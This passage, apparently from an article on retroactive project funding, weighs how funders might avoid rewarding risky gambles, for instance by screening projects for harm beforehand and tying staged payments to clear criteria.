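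The funder could prevent this by paying only what the campaign was worth before anyone knew the result, which in this case is nothing. But it would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which is at least as hard as judging the original proposal. It would also have to refuse to reward people who had visibly succeeded, and investors might still take the gamble if they expected another funder to be less strict.

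A safer arrangement is to check a project for possible harm before it starts and decide only the size of the payment afterwards. This suits an explainer video, whose worst result is usually that nobody watches it. For a project like the game, a funder could pay part of the grant at the start and the rest when players can try it. An LTFF manager said the fund would probably try to tie payments to clear criteria if it made a similar grant again, but warned that agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to assess an application.
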